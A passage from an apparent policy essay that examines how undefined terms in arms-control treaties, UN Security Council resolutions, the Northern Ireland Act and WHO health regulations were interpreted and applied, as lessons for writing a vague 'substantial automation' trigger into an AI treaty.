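This also removes the comparison that makes "quantities" manageable in Article I. A vaccine trial needs a certain amount of anthrax, and an inspector can compare the stock with the need, as the inspectors in Iraq did with growth medium. No research programme needs a particular share of automation, so an inspector has no similar benchmark for "substantial". Drafters could supply one by stating what the trigger is meant to prevent. For example, they might define automation as substantial when a laboratory's progress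 has become too fast for the other government to follow through yearly reports. That definition would still be vague, but experts could at least argue about the same question.

An AI treaty would probably also be harder to clarify later. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention could declare that it covers genetic engineering because none of them admitted to wanting engineered weapons. If the parties to an AI treaty had to decide whether a new technique counted as automation, a state whose laboratory had just adopted it would have a strong reason to say no, because it might otherwise soon face inspections.

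Borderline cases would also be harder to avoid under an AI treaty than under the Biological Weapons Convention. A government that wants to stay clearly within the Convention can usually do so, because honest vaccine research rarely needs anything like five kilograms of virulent anthrax. A laboratory that automates a little more of its work each month will pass through every doubtful case between one per cent and ninety-five per cent automation, even if it behaves honestly. The parties to an AI treaty would therefore have to deal with the vague part of their trigger, probably within a few years of signing.

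## Leaving the central terms undefined: the nuclear treaties

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention at least agreed on a test of purpose. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), opened for signature in July 1968, forbids most countries to manufacture nuclear weapons but does not define "manufacture", or even "nuclear weapon". It still has 191 parties and has lasted more than half a century. Five of them are nuclear-weapon states under the treaty and must pursue negotiations on disarmament. The others give up nuclear weapons, accept inspections and keep a right to peaceful nuclear energy.

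The drafters specified exactly which states count as nuclear-weapon states. Article IX of UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines them as states that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. No other state could ever qualify, because the date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature. India exploded what it called a peaceful device in 1974, but it could still join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and it has not joined.

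The drafters could hardly have left this definition open. If the treaty had given special rights to "advanced nuclear powers", every ambitious government would have had a reason to become one. The drafters could also use a past date easily, because all five states had announced their tests. An AI trigger can't use a past date, because it has to refer to something that hasn't happened yet.

### "Manufacture", and how close a state may come

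Making a nuclear bomb takes a long series of steps, from enriching uranium or separating plutonium to shaping the metal and building the explosives that compress it. Alva Myrdal, Sweden's delegate to the talks, pointed out in 1966 that a ban on the final act of manufacture would apply only late in that series. She asked whether the drafters could find a step in the middle to ban instead, but they kept the word "manufacture" in Article II.

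Other delegations asked the United States what "manufacture" covered. William Foster, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave the American reply to a Senate committee on 10 July 1968, and the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) reprints it. The United States thought it impossible "at this time" to write a comprehensive definition, but offered guidance now known as the Foster criteria. Facts indicating that an activity's purpose was to acquire a nuclear explosive device would "tend to show non-compliance". Building a prototype would count as manufacture, as would making components useful only in such a device. Enriching uranium, stockpiling fissionable material for a peaceful programme and researching plutonium metal would not in themselves break the treaty, provided they were under safeguards. Safeguards are the inspections and accounts by which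 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons.

Purpose matters because much of the equipment has two uses. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to the few per cent that a power station needs or to the roughly 90 per cent that a bomb needs. Iran developed fast, precise detonators useful in a nuclear weapon, and told the IAEA that they were for civilian and conventional military work. Such detonators do have those uses, so an investigator has to look at other evidence, such as who ran the project and whether they hid it.

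A government can also use the criteria to see how far it can go. It can enrich uranium under inspection, accumulate a stock, train engineers and build missiles without making anything useful only in a bomb. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), American officials warned during the negotiations that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" and then withdraw from the treaty. Japan, for example, owns about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, enough for thousands of bombs, although most of it is in Britain and France. Few governments accuse Japan of manufacturing weapons, because it has a civilian use for the material and the IAEA inspects it.

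Arms Control Wonk (2008), a specialist blog, cites Goldblat's view that nobody has challenged the criteria. The other parties' silence gives the American reply some weight, but less than a definition they had all adopted would have. The words "tend to show" also leave much to the judgment of whoever applies them.

The United States itself found the NPT's undefined terms difficult to apply. In 2005 the State Department concluded that Iran had violated Article II, citing the breadth and secrecy of its programme and the lack of a reasonable economic justification. Some experts disputed that intentions could turn otherwise lawful activities into a violation. Two years later US intelligence agencies judged that Iran had worked on nuclear weapons until 2003 and then stopped, which supports the suspicion about the earlier years. The State Department called the issue "unresolved" in 2010 and resolved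 in 2016. The Congressional Research Service still considers it unclear whether Iran has violated the NPT, which has no procedure for determining violations.

Governments have usually avoided deciding what "manufacture" means by relying on safeguards agreements, which set an easier test. A state must declare all its nuclear material, and inspectors can check the declaration without knowing what the state intends. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement in 2005 and again in June 2025 without having to define the term.

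The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran went further by listing particular weapons-related activities. It banned computer simulations of nuclear explosive devices and allowed certain detonation systems only with the approval of a joint commission. This list was close to the middle link that Myrdal had looked for, but it applied only to Iran, and the deal is no longer in effect.

### "Transfer" and "control": American bombs in Europe

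Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and Article II forbids the other parties to receive them. When the talks began, the United States already kept nuclear weapons at bases in allied countries. American personnel guarded them, but in a war allied pilots could drop some of them from their own aircraft. Whether that would be a forbidden transfer depended on what counted as a transfer and when it took place.

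The Soviet Union was most worried about West Germany. The United States had proposed a Multilateral Force, a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries, which might have given West Germany a share in control of the missiles. By the end of 1966 the Americans had dropped the plan, and the two superpowers could agree to ban transfer "to any recipient whatsoever", a phrase that covers groups of states as well as single ones. But the United States did not intend to give up its existing arrangements.

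In 1967 the United States gave its allies written answers to their questions about the draft Non-Proliferation Treaty. It said that the treaty dealt only with what it prohibited, which included the transfer of bombs and warheads but not of aircraft or missiles, and that it did not affect joint planning. The United States also said that stationing American weapons on allied territory involved no transfer of the weapons or of control over them "unless and until a decision were made to go to war", when the treaty would no longer be controlling.

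American officials showed these answers to Soviet diplomats that spring, more than a year before the treaty opened for signature, and the Soviets did not object. The Soviet Union therefore signed knowing how the United States interpreted the terms. Each superpower had obtained what it cared about most, because the plan for the fleet that the Soviets opposed had been abandoned and the United States could keep its bombs in Europe.

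Other governments had less information. About sixty signed on 1 July 1968, a week before the United States sent the treaty to the Senate and published the answers. Critics of nuclear sharing can reasonably say that an understanding between two superpowers and their allies did not bind everyone else. But the treaty did not enter into force until March 1970, so a government that disliked the American reading had time to object before it ratified.

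The wartime exception is the weakest part of the American case, because the NPT has no provision under which it lapses in war. Suspending the treaty as nuclear war approached would also be odd, since it is intended to make such a war less likely. NATO governments reply that the question has never arisen, because the United States keeps control of the weapons in peacetime.

No inspector checks who controls the bombs, and nuclear sharing has lasted mainly through practice. Russia criticised it for years, but in 2023 announced that it would station its own nuclear weapons in Belarus. President Vladimir Putin argued that the United States had done the same for decades. At the NPT Review Conference in New York in April and May 2026, several states again criticised nuclear sharing, while Western European delegations defended it as compatible with the letter of the treaty (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026,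 *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). An early draft of the final document expressed concern about possible new arrangements, but the last draft omitted the subject.

### "Peaceful purposes": Iran's enrichment

Article IV preserves every party's "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy "for peaceful purposes", as long as the party complies with Articles I and II. It does not mention enrichment or explain how to recognise a peaceful purpose. The law article *What's Intent Got to Do With It?* found very little material on what "peaceful purposes" includes. American officials had instead listed warning signs of a non-peaceful purpose, such as unmarked nuclear facilities.

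Iran maintains that the right in Article IV covers enrichment, because a country that produces nuclear energy needs fuel. It can cite Foster's 1968 reply, in which the United States accepted enrichment under safeguards. The Review Conferences of 2000 and 2010 also agreed that states should respect each country's choices about its fuel cycle. American governments have answered that Article IV does not mention enrichment and that Iran lost the benefit of the doubt by hiding facilities. The first argument is rather weak, since the article does not mention reactors either. The second is much stronger, because the right covers only peaceful purposes and Foster accepted enrichment only under safeguards.

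The interim agreement of November 2013 left open whether Iran had a right to enrich uranium. It referred to a future "mutually defined enrichment programme". Within hours, John Kerry, the US secretary of state, denied that the agreement recognised a right to enrich, while President Hassan Rouhani told Iranians that it did. The 2015 deal avoided the argument by setting temporary numerical limits. Iran could enrich uranium to 3.67 per cent, hold up to 300 kilograms of it as uranium hexafluoride, and use up to 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type. Inspectors could measure all of this, and the Congressional Research Service reports that Iran complied.

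President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in July 2019 and eventually enriched uranium to 60 per cent, a level that takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. The IAEA estimates that it accumulated more than 400 kilograms at that level. Iran cited medical uses when it began enriching to 60 per cent. The American delegate in New York described enrichment "to levels with no civilian purpose", according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). A stock that large would be hard to justify under a test like the one in the Biological Weapons Convention, but the NPT does not require a party to justify its quantities.

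The Security Council has acted without settling the meaning of Article IV. Between 2006 and 2010 it acknowledged Iran's rights under the article but also ordered Iran to suspend enrichment, which it could do because duties under the UN Charter take priority over those under other treaties. The order lapsed in 2016 and revived with the other UN sanctions in September 2025, although Iran denies that it is in force.

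The United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. The IAEA has since stopped almost all its work in the country and cannot say how much enriched uranium Iran has or where it is. Iran has not changed its position on the treaty. In October its envoy told the General Assembly that no state could rewrite the NPT to undermine the right to nuclear energy, according to an Iranian state media report, Press TV's *No state can rewrite NPT to undermine Tehran’s right to nuclear energy* (2026).

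A month later, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman said the country was not discussing the nuclear details and did not intend to suspend or reduce enrichment. Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026), from Russia's state news agency, mentions reports that Qatar and Pakistan had proposed an enrichment limit of 3.67 per cent, the same as in 2015. Foreign minister Abbas Araghchi thought "a fair solution" was possible but ruled out sending the enriched uranium abroad, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran's FM sets red line on enriched uranium* (2026). Any deal will probably again set a percentage limit on enrichment and leave "peaceful purposes" undefined.

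### "Good faith" and "at an early date"

Article VI requires every party to pursue negotiations "in good faith" on effective measures to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date", and on nuclear disarmament. Grammatically, "at an early date" applies only to ending the arms race, so the text sets no time for disarmament. It also does not define "effective measures".

In July 1996 the International Court of Justice addressed the article in an advisory opinion on the legality of nuclear weapons. The judges found unanimously that states must pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith and "bring to a conclusion" those negotiations. Papić explains that if the duty were only to try, the nuclear-weapon states could negotiate, fail and carry on as before. Because the Court read it as a duty to reach a result, they cannot simply agree not to disarm. She thinks the content of the duty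 otherwise remains unclear.

The opinion does not bind the nuclear-weapon states, and American officials have since argued that Article VI requires only the pursuit of negotiations. The Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested nuclear weapons, sought a binding judgment against Britain. In 2016 the judges split eight to eight, and the Court dismissed the case on its president's casting vote. It held that no legal dispute had existed between the two countries when the Marshall Islands filed the case, so it never considered whether Britain had negotiated in good faith.

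Review Conferences have supplied some detail. In 2000 the parties agreed on thirteen practical steps towards disarmament, and in 2010 on a longer plan of action. The 2026 draft would have reaffirmed these commitments, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). But during negotiations, the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove more specific promises to reduce the number and role of their weapons. Flatoff and Kimball describe this cooperation as methodical, although the five agreed on little else.

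The disarmament section lost references to the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START, and the principle that an indefinite treaty does not mean indefinite possession. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, had expired that February. The final draft called instead for "constructive dialogue", which might help future arms control discussions.

On 22 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that there was no consensus even on this text, and he did not put it forward. He said a paragraph on Iran was a very important reason. The United States insisted on a statement that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the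 five powers for resisting serious talks on disarmament. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, notes that three conferences in a row had never failed before. The next conference is due in 2031.

Some of the disarmament that Article VI calls for has happened. The world's nuclear arsenals fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 today, mostly through American and Soviet or Russian reductions, many of them under treaties with exact limits. It is difficult to judge how much the NPT contributed, because the end of the Cold War gave both governments strong other reasons to disarm. States without nuclear weapons can still cite Article VI when the arsenals grow, but they have no agreed standard of progress and no body to enforce one.

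### What counts as a nuclear explosion?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The drafters took these words from the partial ban of 1963 and again did not define "explosion". The omission mattered less in the earlier treaty because underground tests remained legal. The 1996 treaty bans nuclear explosions everywhere, so the legality of very small tests depends on what counts as an explosion.

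During the negotiations, the nuclear powers had considered allowing tests below a certain size, but disagreed on the size. In August 1995 President Clinton announced that the United States would seek a ban with no permitted yield. The other nuclear powers came to accept this "zero-yield" understanding in the talks. Under it, a test is illegal if it produces a supercritical chain reaction, however small.

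In a chain reaction, each splitting atom can cause others to split. If every 10 splits cause 9 more, the reaction is subcritical and dies out. If every 10 cause 11, it is supercritical and grows about 14,000-fold in 100 generations. The line between them is exact, so the zero-yield understanding is much less vague than "substantial automation". But an experiment can release energy and still count as "zero yield". In December 2022 an American laser experiment released fusion energy equal to about three quarters of a kilogram of TNT. The United States does not regard such experiments as nuclear explosions, although a weapons experiment with a smaller yield would be illegal if it went supercritical.

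The treaty's text does not contain this understanding. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert, says in NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026) that China and Russia may think the treaty permits small chain reactions. Neither government appears to have claimed such a right publicly. The United States, China and Russia all conduct, or are believed to conduct, experiments on weapons materials at their old test sites, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a small experiment went supercritical.

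For several years the State Department has accused Russia of conducting supercritical tests. In October 2025 President Trump called for American testing to resume "on an equal basis" with other countries, and a few days later he said that Russia and China were both testing secretly. His energy secretary said that the American tests then planned would involve no nuclear explosion. China replied that it was keeping its moratorium. The Kremlin said that Russia was keeping its commitments, though Putin also ordered officials to draft proposals for possible test preparations.

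The United States made a more specific accusation on 6 February 2026. Hansler and Atwood (2026), in *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*, quote Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, as saying that China had conducted a test with a nuclear yield on 22 June 2020. He said China had also prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. He claimed that China hid its activities by "decoupling", which means setting off a device in a large cavern to weaken the seismic signal. China called the accusation "outright lies" and an excuse for the United States to resume testing.

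The evidence released so far is thin. A station in Kazakhstan recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 from the direction of China's test site, about 450 miles away, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). An American official said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that watches for nuclear tests, thought the wave pattern was consistent with an explosion but could not rule out a natural event from one weak signal. The test-ban organisation, which runs the station, reported two very small events 12 seconds apart and could not determine their cause with confidence. Its network can reliably detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more.

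The missing definition matters much more to the accusation against Russia than to the one against China. An explosion of hundreds of tons would break the ban under any definition, so the main disagreement with China is about what happened. DiNanno said that China hid its tests because it knew that they violated its commitments. A Russian experiment equivalent to a few kilograms of TNT might be illegal under the American reading and legal under a looser one.

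The treaty provides for on-site inspections, which 30 of the 51 members of its executive council would have to approve. An inspection might find traces of a sizeable underground test, but it would have more trouble detecting a tiny one inside a steel vessel. The treaty is not yet in force, because all 44 states listed in an annex must ratify it first. Nine of them have no ratification in place, including the United States and China, which have signed but not ratified, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. For now, signatories have only the general duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

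In May 2026 the United States, Britain and France jointly endorsed a "zero-yield standard" and better ways to detect tests of any size. At the Review Conference, however, the American delegation tried unsuccessfully to remove support for the test-ban treaty from the draft. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) reports that on 30 September the United States set off conventional explosives underground in an experiment meant to improve detection of low-yield nuclear tests. Better detection could make the understanding easier to apply, but the treaty would still not contain the definition.

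### When an undefined term lasts

The cases suggest that an undefined term can last if inspection or settled practice gives it a meaning. Inspectors have made "manufacture" workable for most countries by checking nuclear material, and decades of practice have given "transfer" a meaning that NATO and Russia both use. Neither inspection nor practice has settled what "good faith" means, so it remains a source of grievance. The smallest nuclear experiments raise much the same problem, because nobody outside a test site can observe what is done there.

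Iran is a partial exception to this pattern. After 2016 it accepted some of the most intrusive inspections in the world, but the dispute over "peaceful purposes" returned within three years. Inspectors could show that Iran was enriching uranium to below 3.67 per cent, but this satisfied the other parties only while they accepted that limit as good enough. Trump objected to the deal itself, not to the inspectors' measurements. Inspection therefore needs a test that the parties have agreed on and continue to accept.

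Nuclear sharing is also an imperfect example, because the settled practice is that of the states that station the weapons and of their allies. Many other parties still object, but they can do little short of leaving the treaty, which would hurt them more than NATO. A practice may last because its objectors are weak, so the example is less reassuring for a treaty between two rivals of similar strength.

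Defining a term exactly prevents arguments over its meaning, but a state can still object to the result. India has complained for decades that the 1967 date divides the world into nuclear haves and have-nots, though nobody disputes what the date means.

Settled practice would be hard to establish for "substantial automation". NATO's arrangements stayed much the same for decades, and other governments knew roughly what they were tolerating. AI companies automate their research in private, and the extent of automation can change within months. Even if a rival government accepted one year's level, an interpreter could infer little about whether it accepted the next year's.

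## Vague triggers in force and who decides that they are met

Most undefined terms in the nuclear treaties concern what a state may do at any time, whereas a trigger needs somebody to declare that its condition has been met. Governments have had to make such declarations, or have refused to, under two Security Council resolutions, a British statute on Irish unity and the World Health Organization's rules on epidemics. All four texts use words such as "significant" or "likely", but they differ greatly in who applies those words and what happens if that person does nothing.

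### "Serious consequences" for Iraq

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, Security Council Resolution 678 authorised other states to use "all necessary means" to drive it out. In 1991 Resolution 687 set the ceasefire terms, which among other things required Iraq to eliminate its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq obstructed the weapons inspectors for years, and they left in December 1998. In autumn 2002 the United States wanted the Council to authorise force in advance if Iraq again failed to comply. France and Russia wanted the Council to make that decision later.

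The compromise was Resolution 1441, which all fifteen members supported on 8 November 2002. It found Iraq already in "material breach" and gave it "a final opportunity" to comply under stricter inspections (full text in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in ‘Material Breach’ of Disarmament Obligations*, 2002). Any false declaration or failure to cooperate fully would be a further breach, after which the Council would meet "to consider the situation". In the next paragraph, the Council recalled that it had repeatedly warned Iraq of "serious consequences". The American Society of International Law noted in *Security Council Resolution 1441 on Iraq's Final Opportunity to Comply* that this phrase was widely understood to include armed force.

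The resolution named nobody to declare those consequences due. It also left open what would follow if the Council met and could not agree.

The UN Security Council's *4644th meeting* (2002) records the speeches after the vote, in which delegates said that the resolution had no "automaticity", meaning the use of force without further involvement by the Council. John Negroponte, the American ambassador, said there were no "hidden triggers" and that any further breach would return to the Council for discussion. But he added that if the Council then failed to act decisively, the resolution did not stop any state from enforcing earlier resolutions. Jeremy Greenstock, for Britain, also promised a discussion and said his government would ensure that Iraq was disarmed. The French ambassador welcomed the disappearance of "all elements of automaticity". Mexico said that force required the Council's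 explicit prior authorisation, and Ireland said that the Council would decide on any action.

Security Council members could all reject "automaticity" in Resolution 1441 because the word had two meanings. For the United States and Britain, "no automaticity" meant that the Council had to discuss the matter before anyone attacked Iraq, while for Mexico and Ireland it meant that the Council had to decide. In a joint statement on the day the resolution was adopted, *Letter dated 8 November 2002* (Zhang, Lévitte and Lavrov, 2002), China, France and Russia said that the chief inspectors would report a failure to comply and that it would be "for the Council to take a position", but they did not say what would happen if the Council took none.

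The legal case for invading Iraq in 2003 rested on reviving the authority to use force that the Security Council had granted in Resolution 678 in 1990. Britain's attorney general, Peter Goldsmith, explained the argument in secret advice to the prime minister, Tony Blair, on 7 March 2003 (Goldsmith, 2005, *Full text*). On this argument, the ceasefire had suspended the authority without ending it, so a sufficiently serious breach of the ceasefire could revive it. Britain had always held that only the Council could find such a breach. The United States held that a breach was a matter of objective fact, which any state could assess for itself. Goldsmith knew of no other government that agreed with the Americans.

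Both sides could draw on the drafting history. France had proposed that Iraqi conduct should count as a further breach only "when assessed" as one by the Council, and both France and Russia had asked for an express requirement of a further decision. The final text contained neither proposal. American lawyers concluded that the Council only had to "consider" the matter, not "decide" it. In the later paragraphs of his advice, reproduced in *The Attorney-General's advice of 7 March*, Goldsmith was impressed by the lawyers' sincerity but found their evidence thin, because the negotiators had mostly met in private and kept no agreed record. He also recognised that France might have accepted "consider" because it left room to argue that a second resolution was necessary. On the American reading, force could go ahead even if an overwhelming majority of the Council opposed it, which made the promised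 meeting "a procedural formality".

The rejected amendments make the American reading more defensible than its critics often allow. But they show only that the Council declined to require another decision, which falls far short of authorising an invasion without one. Mexico and Ireland had said publicly before the invasion that the Council had given no such authorisation.

Goldsmith advised that a second resolution was the safest course. He thought there was "a reasonable case" that war would be lawful without one, but that a court might well disagree. The head of the armed forces wanted a clearer answer. On 13 March Goldsmith concluded that the "better view" was that war would be lawful, provided there was strong evidence that Iraq had wasted its final opportunity. His office wrote to Blair's that whether Iraq had done so was "a judgment for the Prime Minister", and a reply the next day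 confirmed Blair's "unequivocal view" that it had. The Iraq Inquiry's *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action*, part of an official British investigation, found it unclear what grounds Blair had relied on. The letters did not mention the inspectors, whose views Goldsmith had called highly significant.

So Blair decided the matter for Britain, by letter, although his government had long held that only the Council could do so. On 17 March the United States, Britain and Spain gave up on a second resolution, and the invasion began three days later. In its *Letter dated 20 March 2003* (2003), the US Mission to the UN told the Council that existing resolutions authorised the war. The chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, had said two weeks earlier that his remaining work would take months. American investigators later found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

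Few governments accepted the legal claim. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, found that a clear majority of UN members opposed starting the war without the Council's backing. UN News' *Lessons of Iraq war underscore importance of UN Charter* (2004) quotes Secretary-General Kofi Annan as saying in September 2004 that "from the Charter point of view it was illegal". No international court ruled on the question, and by then a ruling would have made little practical difference to Iraq.

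### Iran: sanctions that return unless the Council votes to stop them

The drafters of Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously in July 2015, did specify what would happen if the Council could not agree. The resolution endorsed the nuclear deal with Iran and lifted the UN sanctions that earlier resolutions had imposed. Western governments wanted to be able to restore them if Iran cheated, but they knew that Russia or China could veto new sanctions. The procedure for restoring the old ones, usually called snapback, worked like this:

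1. A state participating in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it believes constitutes "significant non-performance" of commitments.
2. Any Council member may propose a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council votes within 30 days of the notification.
4. If no such resolution passes, the old sanctions apply again once the 30 days are over.

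Council resolutions need nine votes and no veto from a permanent member, so a permanent member can normally block sanctions against an ally. Here the vote was on continuing sanctions relief, so a veto would bring the sanctions back. Britain, France or the United States could start the process and ensure that it succeeded, even if the other fourteen members voted to continue the relief.

The resolution did not define "significant", but this hardly mattered because the clause depended on what the notifying state believed. Opponents instead argued about which states could use the procedure and whether they had followed it properly.

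The United States tried to use the snapback procedure to restore UN sanctions on Iran in August 2020, two years after President Trump had left the nuclear deal. The Security Council resolution listed the United States among the deal's participants, and American lawyers argued in a memorandum circulated by the United Nations (2020) that this gave the country "a fixed right" to start the procedure. Thirteen of the fifteen Council members disagreed, and the Council's president, Indonesia's ambassador, took no action on the notification. A month later, the United States announced that the sanctions were back in force, but almost all other countries continued to treat them as lifted. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

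Britain, France and Germany (the E3) had a much better claim because they had never left the deal. Their right to restore sanctions was due to expire with Resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025. On 28 August they notified the Council that they believed Iran to be in significant non-performance. The German Federal Foreign Office published their ministers' reasons, which included a stock of highly enriched uranium of more than nine "significant quantities", the IAEA's unit for roughly the amount of material that could make one bomb. The ministers also said that the IAEA could no longer account for the stock.

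Russia and China had a rival draft that would have extended the deal and the resolution by six months, until 18 April 2026, according to Security Council Report (2025), a research organisation that follows the Council. The Council voted twice:

| Date | Draft | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Keep the sanctions lifted | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| 26 September 2025 | Extend the deal and resolution by six months | 4 | 9 | 2 |

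China, Russia, Pakistan and Algeria voted for both drafts. Neither draft came close to the nine votes needed, so both failed without the vetoes that the procedure relied on. The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. New York time on 27 September.

Iran had rejected the notification on the day the E3 sent it. The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) said the notification violated the deal's own dispute mechanism, under which a complaint went to a joint commission of the participants and could then go to their foreign ministers and an advisory board. A letter to the Council that the United Nations (2025) circulated argued that the whole process had to start with this mechanism. The Europeans replied that they had begun it in January 2020 without success. In a letter on the nuclear agency's website, the Islamic Republic of Iran also argued that the E3 lacked legal standing because they had not kept their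 own commitments under the deal. It said Russia and China shared this position. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry statement on the United Kingdom, Germany, and France’s unlawful actions* (2025) took a similar position.

The European case is probably stronger on the text, because the resolution required only a participant's belief, and Iran was enriching uranium to many times the agreed level. The complaint about standing has some moral force, since Iran got very little of the promised trade once the Americans had left. But the procedure would have been almost impossible to use if a participant lost the right to complain whenever its own performance was poor.

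On 18 October 2025 Iran, Russia and China wrote jointly that Resolution 2231 had expired and that the Council's work on the subject was over. They do not accept that the old sanctions are back in force, though the European Union and Britain had already restored them in their own law. UN sanctions depend on governments to stop shipments and freeze accounts, so the snapback worked where governments agreed with it. It did much less to restrain Russia, the most likely seller of the weapons that the revived sanctions ban.

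### A border poll when a majority "appears likely"

The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 largely ended three decades of violence over whether Northern Ireland should stay in the United Kingdom or join the Republic of Ireland. It left that question to a vote in Northern Ireland and another in the Republic. Under the Northern Ireland Act 1998, the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland, a British government minister, may order the northern vote on any date. The minister must order one "if at any time it appears likely to him" that a majority of those voting would choose a united Ireland. Polls must be at least seven years apart.

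The Act names who decides and requires that person to act once they judge the condition met, but it does not say what counts as evidence. Suppose a survey finds 40 per cent for unity, 45 per cent for the United Kingdom and 15 per cent undecided. Unity would win if more than two thirds of the undecided chose it, and the survey cannot show whether they would. Election results are no easier to use, because people also choose parties for reasons unrelated to the border, and some parties take no position on it.

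"Likely" is also vague. If a hypothetical average of good surveys had a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of two percentage points, 50.2 per cent support for unity would mean about a 54 per cent chance of a majority. That is enough if "likely" means more likely than not, but a minister who wanted to be 90 per cent sure would wait until support reached about 52.6 per cent. Opinion could take years to move those 2.4 points.

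Raymond McCord, a Belfast campaigner whose son was killed by loyalist paramilitaries in 1997, asked the courts to make the government publish a policy on how it would decide whether to call a referendum on Irish unity. His request was reasonable, because a minister belongs to a party with its own interests, and from 2017 to 2019 the British government depended in Parliament on the votes of Northern Ireland's largest unionist party. Without published criteria, outsiders can hardly tell whether a minister who decides against a referendum is judging honestly or serving the party's interests.

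The High Court in Belfast dismissed his case in June 2018. It held that Parliament had deliberately left the minister room for flexible political judgement, and that neither the Act nor the Agreement required a published policy. Election results and opinion polls could count as evidence, but the minister decided how to weigh them. The Court of Appeal agreed in April 2020, but held that the minister must reflect honestly on the evidence and must call a poll if it leads to the conclusion that a majority is likely.

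Under the judgments, the minister is free to decide borderline cases but probably not clear ones. If every survey for two years showed 60 per cent for unity and the minister still refused a poll, a judge could find the refusal irrational or dishonest. A working group of academics led from University College London suggested in 2021 that a minister could consider surveys, qualitative research, demographic data, a vote in the Northern Ireland Assembly, and the votes cast and seats won in elections. It did not propose a formula, which would have the drawback of giving campaigners a number to aim at.

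No poll has taken place under the Act. Successive ministers have said the condition is not met, and most surveys have supported them. Irish nationalists complain about the missing criteria and dispute the timing, but they still direct their demands at the minister the Act names. The real test would come if a minister refused a poll when the surveys were close, which has not happened yet.

### Four questions about an outbreak

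The minister in London makes a single judgement, but the International Health Regulations, which the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) revised in 2005 after the SARS epidemic, require two. A government decides whether to report an event, and the WHO's Director-General decides whether it is a "public health emergency of international concern". The definition has no numerical threshold and requires an "extraordinary event" that poses a health risk to other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response.

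For the report, the Regulations provide a decision instrument. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require notification. For most other events, officials answer four questions:

- Is the public health impact of the event serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

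If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making its assessment.

On 31 December 2019 the health commission in Wuhan, China, published a notice about 27 cases of pneumonia of unknown cause. An official with only that notice could answer the four questions. Seven of the cases were severe and some were linked to the same market, which suggests a serious impact, so the first answer is probably yes. The second is clearly yes, because the instrument gives an unknown cause as an example of an unusual event. Two yes answers are enough for notification. The third question is harder, because the commission reported no clear evidence that the disease passed between people, but Wuhan had eleven million inhabitants and an international airport. The fourth answer is probably yes, because SARS had led to travel restrictions in 2003.

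The official would not have had to settle the argument about spread. In general, a dispute over one question changes the result only if exactly one of the other three answers is yes. If two or more are yes, the government must notify anyway, and if none are, a single yes is not enough. The instrument is therefore less sensitive to its vague wording than it looks.

A trigger still depends on somebody applying it. The WHO's office in China found the notice about pneumonia cases in Wuhan on the Wuhan Municipal Health Commission's website. The WHO asked for information on 1 January 2020 and Chinese officials provided it on 3 January, although the International Health Regulations ask for a first reply within 24 hours. The Regulations also let the WHO act on reports from other sources, so a government's delay cannot keep an event off the agenda altogether.

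Haustein and colleagues (2011), in *Should This Event Be Notified to the World Health Organization?*, tested whether officials in different countries would apply the instrument in the same way. In 2009 they sent ten fictitious events to the notification offices of 193 countries, and 74 per cent replied. A panel of experts judged the same events separately. On the typical event, 78 per cent of the offices gave the same answer. The median share of offices that agreed was 82 per cent (range 76 to 91) for the five events that the panel thought notifiable, but only 51 per cent, about what chance would produce, for the events that the panel would not have notified.

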